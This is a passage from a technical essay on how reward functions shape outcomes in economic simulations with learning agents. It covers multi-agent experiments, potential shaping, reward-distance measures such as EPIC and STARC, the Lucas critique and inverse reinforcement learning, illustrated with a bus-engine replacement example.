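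Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, come closest to changing only the reward. They trained agents with the same learning algorithm in nine games and varied the weight each agent's reward gives to other players' points relative to its own. At a weight of 0, an agent is rewarded only for its own points, and at 1 it is rewarded for the group's total. The table gives average group totals for four of the games. In Gift Refinement, players can give away tokens, which then become more valuable. In Coop Mining, they can mine iron on their own or work together to mine gold, which is worth more.

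| Weight on another player's point | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| **Harvest (open map)** | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| **Gift Refinement** | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| **Coop Mining** | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

The agents share their points without creating or destroying any, so the group totals are comparable across columns. In Clean Up, a weight of ¼ produces a higher total than a weight of 1. In Harvest, a weight of ¼ barely raises the total, while a weight of 1 raises it to six times what selfish agents earn. In Coop Mining, any of the four positive weights is enough to raise the total.

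A small change in a reward weight can change the outcome abruptly. Willis and colleagues lowered agents' self-interest in steps, with five random starts. In one of their seven-player games, the group total averaged 295 when each agent valued its own reward three times as much as that of each other player. When agents valued their own reward two and a half times as much, the total averaged 540, and lowering self-interest further did not raise it. But the same agents continued training at each step, so the less selfish agents had also trained for longer. Separating the two effects would require a control group trained for the same extra time with the old reward.

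A reward that raises the total points agents earn can also make their distribution much less equal. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a preferred division of rewards, expressed as an angle. The preferred division gives everything to the agent itself at 0°, is equal at 45°, and gives everything to others at 90°. The agent's reward is its own points minus a penalty for any gap between the preferred and actual divisions. They trained populations of 30 agents, who played in groups of five. The equality score runs from 0, if one agent gets everything, to 1, if all get the same.

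| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All at 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All at 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All at 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Harvest, the population of pure altruists has the highest total and the lowest equality. Even when everyone wants others to have the apples, somebody has to take them, and a few agents specialised in doing so while the rest held back. Whether altruism improves the outcome therefore depends on how the planner's objective values equality.

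McKee and colleagues credit the mixed populations' success to their diversity, but the results in the table don't establish this. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the advantage in Clean Up could come from the lower average angle. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations collected 764 points in Harvest and 6 in Clean Up, against 666 and 1 for the uniform ones, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. McKee and colleagues also chose the penalty weight that worked best in tests with pure altruists, which may have put the other populations at a disadvantage.

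Studies of other settings also find that outcomes depend on the reward. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of the drivers in a simulated city with learning vehicles and gave these vehicles one of six rewards, ranging from altruistic to malicious. The effect on other road users varied greatly with the reward.

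In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) put five language models in a small economy where generating text uses energy and answering questions correctly earns it. They told the models to maximise either their own energy or the group's, and ran both versions with the same five random seeds. Under the group goal, models chose different tasks and gave energy to others that had run out, sometimes until they ran out themselves. These agents received their goal as an instruction and did not learn from a reward, so the result also depends on how each model interprets the instruction.

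These experiments leave little doubt that changing agents' rewards can change group outcomes a great deal. Their relevance to economic policy is less direct. Most of them use small groups of agents collecting apples, and they compare extreme motives, such as pure selfishness and pure altruism. Two modellers of the same households would usually choose rewards that differ less. Testing Lickel's claim would require ranking two public policies under one household reward and then again under another, with everything else fixed, and none of these experiments does that.

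### Separating the reward from other causes

The indebted household's problem can be solved exactly, so the reversal between the transfer and the moratorium can only come from the penalty. In a simulation with learning agents, outcomes under two rewards could also differ because of chance, unfinished training or the algorithm. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and that it can settle on a poor decision rule without any sign that something is wrong.

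Simulation results depend partly on the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The seed determines the initial conditions, the random events in the economy and the actions that agents try while learning. Results can vary widely between seeds. In the game that Willis and colleagues studied, the group total at a higher level of self-interest averaged 208 across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 231. With one run per reward, chance could easily have hidden or reversed the effect of the reward.

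One remedy is to run both versions of a model with the same seeds and compare the results seed by seed. If $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes of the two versions for the same seed, and $n$ is the number of seeds, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)$$

Pairing runs by seed cancels more of the noise when their outcomes move together more closely across seeds. Sharma used pairing in the basic income experiment, with 22 seeds. When the government pursued a mixture of output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth by 0.039, with a paired 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, too wide to show whether inequality fell. Reaching the same precision without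 pairing would take roughly twenty times as many runs.

Pairing runs by seed may work less well when the reward changes. Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few distinct tax systems the government settles on, and that basic income only adjusts the details, so the outcomes with and without it are closely correlated. A new reward that moved agents from one stable outcome to another would weaken that correlation. An average could then be misleading too, because it might describe an economy that no run produced, halfway between two outcomes. Showing the results of all the runs is safer. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) partly does this by plotting the decision rules of households and firms with confidence bands from ten independent training runs. The bands are wider for firms, whose rule was the hardest to learn.

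Running more seeds does not help if one reward is harder to learn than the other, since training may stop too early in every run. The six rewards that Akman and colleagues gave to vehicles differed in how hard they were to learn. To test for unfinished training, a modeller can freeze all agents but one, retrain that one and measure how much it gains. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) applies this test to a simulated electricity market with ten power generators. Six gained nothing from retraining, and the largest gain was 1.266 per cent. These results suggest that training was nearly complete, but a retrained agent may miss an improvement for the same reason the original did, so the test is better at detecting unfinished training than at ruling it out.

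Another test is to score each group of agents by the other group's reward. If agents trained for reward A do better by reward B than the agents trained for B, the agents trained for B have not learned to pursue their own goal well. This happened in the Clean Up results of Guo and colleagues. Agents with a weight of 1 pursue only the group's total, yet they reached a total of only 970, while agents with a weight of ½ reached 1,780. The goal of the agents with a weight of 1 cannot explain their lower total. Guo and colleagues suggest that when all agents receive the same reward, each finds it hard to tell which of its own actions helped, and some stop contributing.

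Hughes and colleagues tested whether envy and guilt had helped agents to learn. When they delayed the envy or guilt signal so that it came later than the behaviour that caused it, the benefit disappeared. The signal had helped largely by giving agents early feedback about selfish acts whose harm would otherwise appear much later. The original result therefore partly reflects the effect of quicker feedback on a learning algorithm, as well as the effect of caring about fairness.

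The algorithm can matter even when the reward is the same. Brusatin and colleagues kept their firms' reward fixed and varied market conditions and whether the learning firms shared one table of estimates or each kept its own. A single learning firm charged very high prices and sold little when consumers compared only two firms, but it undercut its competitors and sold a great deal when consumers compared five.

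The choice between shared and separate tables affected the whole economy. When consumers compared five firms and at least three learners shared a table, the learners charged about the market price, and output fluctuated less than in the original model. Learners with separate tables divided into groups with different strategies. They earned higher profits than learners with a shared table and made the economy less stable. Whether profit-seeking firms stabilise this economy therefore depends partly on how the programmer stores what the firms learn. If researchers changed the reward and the algorithm together, they could not tell which had caused the difference.

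Repeating a comparison with a second algorithm helps, but both algorithms may exploit the same mistake in the simulation. *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (2025) describes a learning employer whose reward levelled off during training, which usually indicates success, but at a value well above the 0.168 that economic theory predicts. The simulation had two errors, which only the comparison with this known solution revealed. The theory assumes that a single employer is too small to affect the labour market, but the simulation let this one control the ratio of vacancies to job seekers. The simulation also discounted the cost of advertising a vacancy differently from the theory, so the employer underestimated that cost.

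## Comparing rewards within one regime and across regimes

Suppose two teams train households in the same simulated economy, each with its own reward function. One team's households receive an average total reward of 53.5, and the other's receive 28.5. These totals don't show which households are better off or which reward function is more realistic. They don't even show that the households behave differently, because reward functions that look very different can lead to the same decisions.

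### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Multiplying a reward by a positive number rescales every total but doesn't change which decision rule is best. Adding a constant to the reward in every period doesn't either, provided the agent's actions don't affect how long it collects the constant. For example, if the agent never leaves the simulation and the discount factor is 0.95, an extra 1 per period raises the total discounted reward of every decision rule by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. But if a firm leaves the simulation when it goes bankrupt, the extra 1 per period rewards it for surviving, and the firm may become more cautious.

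Potential shaping alters a reward much more. The modeller chooses any function $h$ of the state, called the potential, and replaces $r$ with

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)-h(s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$$

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential it can expect in the next state and loses the potential of the present state. An agent that moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$ gains $\beta h(s_1)$, and one step later it loses $h(s_1)$, which discounting reduces to $\beta h(s_1)$, so the two cancel. After $T$ steps, only $\beta^T h(s_T)-h(s_0)$ remains. The first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started. The totals of all decision rules therefore fall by the same amount, $h(s_0)$, so their ranking doesn't change.

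The explanation of the Bellman equation used the example of a household choosing between spending and saving. Suppose the potential is 25 in the household's present state, 20 in the state that follows spending and 30 in the state that follows saving. Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential.

| | Reward this month | Value of next state | Total at $\beta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original reward: spend** | 10 | 40 | 48 |
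| **Original reward: save** | 6 | 50 | 53.5 |
| **Shaped reward: spend** | 4 | 20 | 23 |
| **Shaped reward: save** | 9.5 | 20 | 28.5 |

Both households save, and saving is better by 5.5 for each, although someone who read only the two formulas would conclude that the first enjoys spending and the second enjoys thrift.

### Why the equivalence fails under new dynamics

The formula for $r_h$ contains the dynamics $p$. If a reform changes the dynamics to $\lambda$ and the modeller keeps the old formula, the gains and payments no longer cancel. The agent then behaves as if it had the original reward plus

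$$\beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\left[p(s'|s,a)-\lambda(s'|s,a)\right]$$

This leftover term favours actions that now lead, on average, to states with lower potential than before. If the reform meant that saving led to the state with potential 30 only half the time and otherwise to the one with potential 20, the household would receive a bonus for saving of 0.95 × (30 − 25) = 4.75 that isn't in the original reward. As Rawat and Rust explain, two rewards that produce the same behaviour under $p$ can therefore produce different behaviour under $\lambda$.

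The problem disappears if the reward depends on the state the agent reaches. The modeller can add $\beta h(s')-h(s)$ to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$, instead of an average over possible next states. This term doesn't contain $p$, so the added amounts cancel under any dynamics. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that for any other added term, there is some reward and some dynamics for which no decision rule is best both before and after the addition.

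Economists usually write rewards as functions of the state and action alone. Any shaping in such a reward has to use an average over possible next states, which ties the reward to one set of dynamics. Shaping also depends on the discount factor, whether it uses this average or the actual next state, so neither version is safe if the discount factor changes.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

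The numerical difference between two rewards is a misleading measure of how differently they rank decision rules. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart but rank all decision rules identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

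Training agents on each reward and comparing their behaviour avoids this mistake but has other weaknesses. Training takes a lot of computation, and a difference in behaviour may only mean that one reward was harder to train on. Gleave and colleagues add that matching behaviour can also mislead. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but an agent's reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses A, as people would, but if A becomes unavailable it chooses C, which people like least.

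Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance that compares the rewards directly, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). Its first step removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\left[\beta r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\beta r(S,A,S')\right]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, without regard to the dynamics. If shaping raises the reward for reaching $s'$ by $\beta h(s')$, it lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ by $h(s')$, and the second term of the formula makes these changes cancel. The third term likewise cancels the potential of $s$, and the last term removes constants.

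The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 does not change the distance.

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the total reward an agent loses, judged by reward A, if it follows the best rule for reward B instead:

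$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\lVert r_A\rVert_2}{1-\beta}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_A,r_B)$$

Here $\lVert r_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of reward A, and $K$ is the largest factor by which a transition is more common in the agents' behaviour than in the sample. The guarantee holds under any dynamics, including those of an unobserved regime, as long as the sample covers the transitions that occur there. But the bound is loose. In a model with ten states and three actions, $K$ can be as high as 300 if the sample weights all transitions equally. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 96,000 times the product of the distance and the size of reward A, so it is informative only for very small distances.

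The drawback of ignoring the dynamics is that EPIC's random draws include transitions that cannot happen, such as a bankrupt household that owns three houses a month later. A hand-written formula gives some number for this transition, though its author probably never considered it. A reward learned by a neural network may give a nearly arbitrary number. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this weakness and proposes DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), which uses the dynamics to choose more realistic transitions for the first step, then computes the same correlation-based distance as EPIC. DARD makes sense if the dynamics will not change much between the setting where the reward was learned and the setting where it will be used, which may not hold after a major reform.

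*STARC* (2023) raises a more basic objection to EPIC. Suppose two rewards assign the same very large values to impossible transitions but opposite values to all possible ones. The shared values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance can be near 0 even though the rewards rank decision rules in opposite orders. EPIC's guarantee still holds, because its bound depends on the size of the reward, which the large values also increase. *STARC* proves that no distance of EPIC's type can limit regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst total rewards an agent can achieve.

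STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that do provide this limit. They ignore one more difference than EPIC does. Within one regime, a modeller can move reward between the possible results of an action without affecting behaviour, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For example, a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability is as good for the agent as a certain 5. One way to remove both this difference and potential shaping is to choose any fixed decision rule $\pi$ and compute

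$$c(r)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[r(s,a,s')+\beta V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from state $s$. The result is the agent's gain from taking action $a$ once before returning to $\pi$. If $\pi$ is the household's best decision rule, saving scores 0 and spending scores −5.5 under both the original and the shaped reward. The second step divides each standardised reward by its size to remove scale, and the third measures the distance between the rescaled rewards.

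In the model with ten states and three actions, a reward consists of 300 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The first step of the standardisation leaves only 20 independent numbers.

Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance is sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret in the given regime. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all decision rules in the same order. Any other distance with these guarantees stays within constant factors of the STARC distance.

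| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Differences it ignores** | Scale, constants, potential shaping | Scale, constants, potential shaping | The same, plus redistribution of reward among next states |
| **Final calculation** | Correlation | Correlation | Distance after rescaling |
| **Use of the dynamics** | None | To choose realistic transitions | To calculate expected rewards and values |
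| **Most suitable use** | Regimes with different dynamics, if the rewards are reliable for unfamiliar transitions | Regimes close to the original | One specified regime |

The household's shaped reward uses an average over next states, so STARC gives it a distance of 0 from the original reward under the old dynamics, while EPIC generally gives a positive distance. Both results are useful, because the two rewards are interchangeable for studying the present regime but not for studying a reform. A modeller who can specify the reform's dynamics can calculate the STARC distance under both the old and new dynamics to see whether the reform makes the choice of reward more important.

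Skalse and Abate show that for any reward, there are two others that are equivalent to it under the old dynamics but at the maximum distance of 1 from each other under the new ones, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. This happens because rewards with the same average under the old probabilities can have very different averages under new ones. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. A reward that gives 1,000 for the first and −990 for the second averages 5, and so does one that gives −990 for the first and 1,000 for the second. If a reform makes the first result happen 60 per cent of the time, the averages become 204 and −194, which makes the action very attractive under the first reward and very unattractive under the second. With larger values, even a tiny change in the probabilities would be enough. A small change in the discount factor can also push equivalent rewards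 this far apart, unless actions have no influence on the next state. These are worst cases, and they don't show how far apart two sensible household rewards would be.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies the use of these measures when the data include only a small share of the possible transitions. EPIC's first step does not remove all of the shaping if the average potential differs between the states where sampled transitions begin and those where they end. The correlation removes the remainder if it is the same for every transition, but gaps in the data can make it vary. Survey data on households would have many such gaps, because few households go bankrupt in any year.

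The measures have further limits in social simulations. They require both rewards to use the same states and actions, so they cannot compare the house-building agents in Zheng and colleagues' simulation with the households in *ABIDES-Economist*. They also compare rewards for only a single agent. When thousands of agents learn, each agent's dynamics include the behaviour of the others, so changing everyone's reward also changes the dynamics each agent faces. A low distance between two rewards therefore guarantees little about the economy as a whole.

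### Whether learning agents escape the Lucas critique

A simulation of a reform normally keeps the agents' reward and changes the regime. Zheng and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, argue that their framework escapes the Lucas critique because its agents adapt to policy. Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, make a similar claim for a general framework in which an outer layer adjusts the environment while agents in an inner layer respond. The conclusion that such a simulation correctly predicts the effects of a reform needs four premises:

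1. People do the best they can, by their own reward, under the regime they face.
2. After a reform, the simulated agents retrain until they do the best they can under the new regime.
3. The simulated agents have the same reward as real people.
4. That reward does not change with the regime.

Adaptation is an advantage over fixed behavioural rules because it supports the second premise, which they violate, but it provides no evidence for the other three. *ADAGE* defines the reward functions as part of the game, like the list of possible actions. One of its demonstrations adjusts how rational the agents are until simulated prices match those from an experiment with human participants. None of the demonstrations tests whether a setting fitted in one regime still works in another.

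The fourth premise needs care because a reward can depend on the regime without causing problems. Zheng and colleagues note that their government in effect alters the workers' rewards when it changes taxes, since taxes affect how many coins workers keep. But the formula that converts coins and labour into utility stays the same, and the simulation calculates the new number of coins. Problems arise when the formula itself contains a number that would be different under another regime.

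The default penalty in the earlier comparison of a transfer and a moratorium is such a number. Apart from shame, the costs it represents depend largely on the law. Suppose shame costs the household 0.15, and a default stays on its record for five years and costs it 0.1 in each of them, starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the penalty is

$$0.15+0.1\,(0.95+0.95^2+0.95^3+0.95^4+0.95^5)=0.58$$

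A modeller who sets the reward for a default at −0.58 has the right number for the existing law. If the government then shortens the credit record to two years, the true penalty falls to 0.15 + 0.1 × (0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.335. Retraining the simulated agents will not change their behaviour, however, because the simulation contains no credit record for the reform to shorten.

The same household as before earns 10 and owes 4, and the government's score is again the household's spending minus 5 for a default.

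| | No policy | Transfer | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation, penalty still 0.58** | 6 (repays) | 8 (repays) | 8 (repays) |
| **After the reform, true penalty 0.335** | 5 (defaults) | 7 (defaults) | 8 (repays) |

After the reform, the household defaults unless it gets the moratorium. The simulation instead predicts that the reform has no effect on defaults and that the transfer and the moratorium are equally good. The 0.58 has the same defect as the fitted coefficients Lucas criticised, because it summarises the consequences of a decision under one set of rules.

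This error is also a case of potential shaping. A more detailed model would include the credit record in the household's state and give a reward of −0.15 for defaulting and −0.1 for each year with a bad record. If the potential of a bad record is the discounted sum of the yearly rewards still to come, shaping moves that whole sum forward to the moment of default and produces the penalty of 0.58. The two models therefore predict the same behaviour under the five-year law, and data from that period cannot distinguish them. Only the detailed model correctly predicts the effect of the reform, because it represents the law in the dynamics, where the modeller can change it.

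Other hand-designed rewards probably contain similar terms. *ABIDES-Economist* rewards households directly for savings. If part of that reward represents security in old age, that part should shrink when the government introduces a generous pension. The model's charge for unsold stock presumably reflects, in part, the cost of borrowing to finance the stock, which changes with interest rates. Even the discount factor may include the risk of dying, which an epidemic would raise.

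### What a counterfactual may hold fixed

Even with the credit record in the model, the reward might change after the reform, because the yearly penalty of 0.1 depends on how lenders treat people with a bad record and the shame depends on how neighbours see them. One could keep finding such dependencies indefinitely, and defenders of learning agents can fairly reply that every counterfactual has to hold something fixed. Lucas held the household's aim fixed when he worked out its response to an income supplement. If we rejected every prediction whose reward might change, we couldn't predict the effects of any reform.

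The reply is right, but it doesn't justify holding just anything fixed. Economists who forecast the effects of interest rates have had to decide what they can hold fixed. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, describe a common method in which the central bank departs from its usual rule while businesses and households go on expecting it to follow that rule, so the bank surprises them again every quarter. This is defensible for small departures over short periods, but people would eventually notice a large or lasting one and change their behaviour. When Kitagawa and Martinalli applied the method to US interest rates in 2006–07, the best path required large surprises several quarters in a row, which made the assumption less credible. They also analyse an alternative in which the bank announces its plans and people's expectations respond.

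The same standard can apply to rewards. The modeller can state what each term stands for and ask whether, and by how much, the reform would affect it. A fixed default penalty is reasonable in a study of a small change in income tax but not in a study of bankruptcy law. A debt moratorium is a harder case because it changes the rules on repayment, and people may feel less ashamed of falling behind if the government has told them they may postpone their debts. The comparison between a moratorium and a transfer could then be wrong even if the penalty was correct before either policy existed. A later section presents evidence on whether people's preferences actually shift after a change of policy.

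### Slow learning and changed preferences

Behaviour after a reform can differ from a model's prediction even if the reward is correct and stays the same, because people may need time to learn. *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?* (Shi, 2022) gives an example in a simulation where the reward is known. A household's reward in each period is the logarithm of its consumption, and it decides how much to store and how much money to hold. Money makes purchases cheaper but loses value with inflation. After the household has adapted to an inflation target of 2 per cent, the central bank raises the target to 10 per cent without telling it.

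At first, the household keeps holding almost as much money in real terms as before. Inflation rises to about 10 per cent and consumption falls by about 40 per cent. The household reduces its money holdings only after about 600 to 700 periods, and its consumption then recovers. If a period were a quarter, which would fit the discount factor of 0.99, the delay would be at least 150 years.

The household's reward never changed, but an observer who saw only the first 600 periods might conclude that it had come to value money more, because it kept holding money even though doing so had become more costly. An observer who also saw the later periods could tell that the reward was the same, because the ratio of consumption to money moves from about 0.17 to near 0.32, the value that economic theory predicts for a fully informed household with that reward. A household whose preferences had changed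 would generally have settled at a different ratio.

Shi also varied how the household learned. Households that tried more random actions adjusted sooner and earned more during the transition, although those that experimented too much did worse in stable times. In a separate comparison, a household that had never experienced a shift in the target took about 1,000 periods to adjust, while households that had been through one or two shifts adjusted faster. Since the reward was the same in all these runs, the differences in timing came from learning. Shi attributes the exact delays mainly to the small steps in which the algorithm updates its estimates, so they do not indicate how long people would take.

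The workers in the simulated economy of Zheng and colleagues can adjust at once when tax rates change. They see the current rates, and early in training, before the government starts to optimise, they face highly random ones and learn to respond to a wide range of taxes. This comes close to Lucas's condition for evaluating policies, that people know and understand the government's rules. The simulation is less suitable for predicting the first year of an unfamiliar policy, when real households may still be behaving as they did under the old one.

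## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

A simulation with learning agents starts from a reward and the dynamics and computes behaviour. To infer a reward, the analyst works backwards, recording what people did in each state, specifying the dynamics, and searching for a reward that would explain those choices. For example, if a bus company keeps running buses with worn engines, its managers presumably find replacements expensive or breakdowns tolerable, and their decisions are evidence of how they weigh the two.

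Economists and computer scientists separately developed methods for inferring a reward from behaviour. In 1987, the economist John Rust published a study of a maintenance manager at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided when to replace each bus's engine. Rust estimated the costs that best explained the manager's decisions. To do this, he extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to choices with consequences over time. Economists call the resulting methods dynamic discrete choice, and use them mainly to predict the effects of new policies.

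Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to machine learning in 2000. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines rewards that nobody knows how to write. For example, a reward for scrambling an egg is hard to write, but many people can demonstrate the task. Their early method looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. Real choices are too noisy for this and depend partly on things the analyst has not recorded, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a probabilistic method, maximum causal entropy IRL, in 2010. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular form of IRL.

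### Maximum causal entropy, step by step

The method describes each action by a list of features $\phi_k$, such as money spent or hours worked, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\sum_k\theta_k\,\phi_k(s,a)$$

The analyst chooses the features and estimates their weights $\theta_k$ from the data. A feature count is the discounted total of one feature over time, averaged over people. If simulated agents have the same feature counts as real people, they also earn the same total reward, whatever the true weights are. But many decision rules produce the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which avoids assuming any pattern that the data do not require. Entropy is a measure of randomness that is zero if an agent always does the same thing in a given state and highest if all actions are equally likely.

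The resulting decision rule maximises a reward plus a bonus for randomness. A "soft" version of the Bellman equation gives the values of actions and states:

$$Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The ordinary Bellman equation counts only the best action, while the soft version counts every action but gives better ones more weight. The probability of each action then follows from the softmax formula:

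$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

An action whose value is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a bus with a worn engine has two months of service left. Each month, the manager either keeps the engine or replaces it at a cost of 2. A new engine lasts until the bus retires. Running a worn engine for a month has an unknown cost in repairs and complaints that the analyst wants to infer. In the company's records, managers kept the worn engine in the first month for 77 per cent of buses, and kept it again in the second month for 82 per cent of those. The average bus therefore ran with a worn engine for 0.77 + 0.77 × 0.82 = 1.40 months, which is the observed feature count. The example ignores discounting, which hardly matters over two months.

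The analyst begins with a guess, say a weight of −1 per month, and solves the soft Bellman equation backwards from the last month. The value of having a worn engine in month two is $\log(e^{-1}+e^{-2})=-0.69$. In month one, keeping the engine is therefore worth −1 − 0.69 = −1.69, and replacing it is worth −2. The softmax formula gives a 58 per cent chance of keeping the engine in month one and 73 per cent in month two, so the expected count is 0.58 + 0.58 × 0.73 = 1.00. Real managers tolerated worn engines for longer than that, so the guess was too harsh. The analyst corrects it in proportion to the gap:

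$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(\text{observed count}-\text{expected count})$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, the new weight is −1 + 0.5 × 0.40 = −0.80. The analyst then solves the soft Bellman equation again with this weight and repeats the correction until the counts match.

| Weight | Keeps engine, month 1 | Keeps engine, month 2 | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 58% | 73% | 1.00 |
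| −0.80 | 66% | 77% | 1.17 |
| −0.68 | 70% | 79% | 1.26 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −0.50 | 77% | 82% | 1.40 |

Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's actions, which matters when outcomes depend on luck. An earlier version of the method, from 2008, maximised the randomness of whole histories, including the part due to chance. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a loss of 100 otherwise. The earlier version in effect lets the agent choose the lucky outcome for a fixed deduction of $\log 2\approx0.69$ from its reward, so it can wrongly predict that the agent will take the shortcut. Applied to household savings, this version would treat stock market luck partly as a choice.

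### The same equations in econometrics

In Rust's model, the manager doesn't choose at random. Each action has an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$ that the manager can see and the analyst cannot. A mechanic may be off sick, or an engine may be making an odd noise. The manager picks the action with the highest total:

$$V(s,\varepsilon)=\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)\right]$$

Rust assumed that these shocks are independent over time and across actions, and that they follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Averaging over the shocks then gives exactly the soft Bellman equation and the softmax formula, which economists call the logit.

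Economists usually estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Gleave and Toyer show that if the reward is linear in its weights, the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed feature count minus the expected one. Ziebart's correction step therefore moves the weights in a direction that increases the likelihood. Rust's algorithm also uses an outer loop to search over weights and an inner loop to solve the soft Bellman equation for each set of weights it tries. With the same features, dynamics and discount factor, both methods would infer a weight of about −0.5 from the bus records.

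Economists and IRL researchers disagree about what causes the randomness. Economists attribute it to circumstances the analyst cannot see. In IRL, the agent prefers to vary its actions or, as Gleave and Toyer put it, makes random mistakes. Rawat and Rust question why people would value the entropy of their own behaviour. They point to a third explanation, by Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay, in which people choose imprecisely because information takes effort to acquire. That model covers only a single decision.

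The data cannot settle this disagreement, but the answer affects how a government should use the results. Suppose people choose between two options with the same inferred value. If their choices vary because of unseen circumstances, having both options is worth $\log 2\approx0.69$ more than having one, because each person can take whichever suits them that day. If their choices vary because of mistakes, the second option adds nothing. A study of whether households benefit from a new type of loan could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same estimates, depending on which explanation it assumes.

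The randomness also matters when a modeller puts an inferred reward into a simulation. With the inferred weight of −0.5, running the worn engine for both months reduces the reward by 1, and replacing it reduces the reward by 2. An agent trained to maximise this reward without shocks or an entropy bonus would never replace an engine, and its buses would run with worn engines for 2.0 months instead of 1.4. The weight describes the managers only together with the randomness the analyst assumed when inferring it.

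### Avoiding repeated solutions

Every trial set of weights requires solving the soft Bellman equation again. Rawat and Rust explain that, with the fast method economists typically use, the computation in each step grows with the cube of the number of states, so a step takes a thousand times as long with ten times as many states.

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way around this in 1993. Their conditional choice probability estimator first measures how often people choose each action in each state. These frequencies already describe how people will behave later, so the analyst can calculate the future consequences of an action without knowing the weights. In the bus example, a manager who keeps the engine in month one can expect 1 + 0.82 = 1.82 months with a worn engine, and has an 18 per cent chance of paying 2 for a replacement in month two. The value of keeping the engine is therefore

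$$1.82\,\theta-0.36+0.47$$

where 0.47 is the average benefit of being able to respond to the second month's shocks, which the analyst can also calculate from the frequencies. Replacing the engine is worth −2. Since 77 per cent of managers keep it, the softmax formula requires a difference in value of $\log(0.77/0.23)=1.21$, and solving for $\theta$ gives about −0.5 again. The analyst never had to solve the soft Bellman equation.

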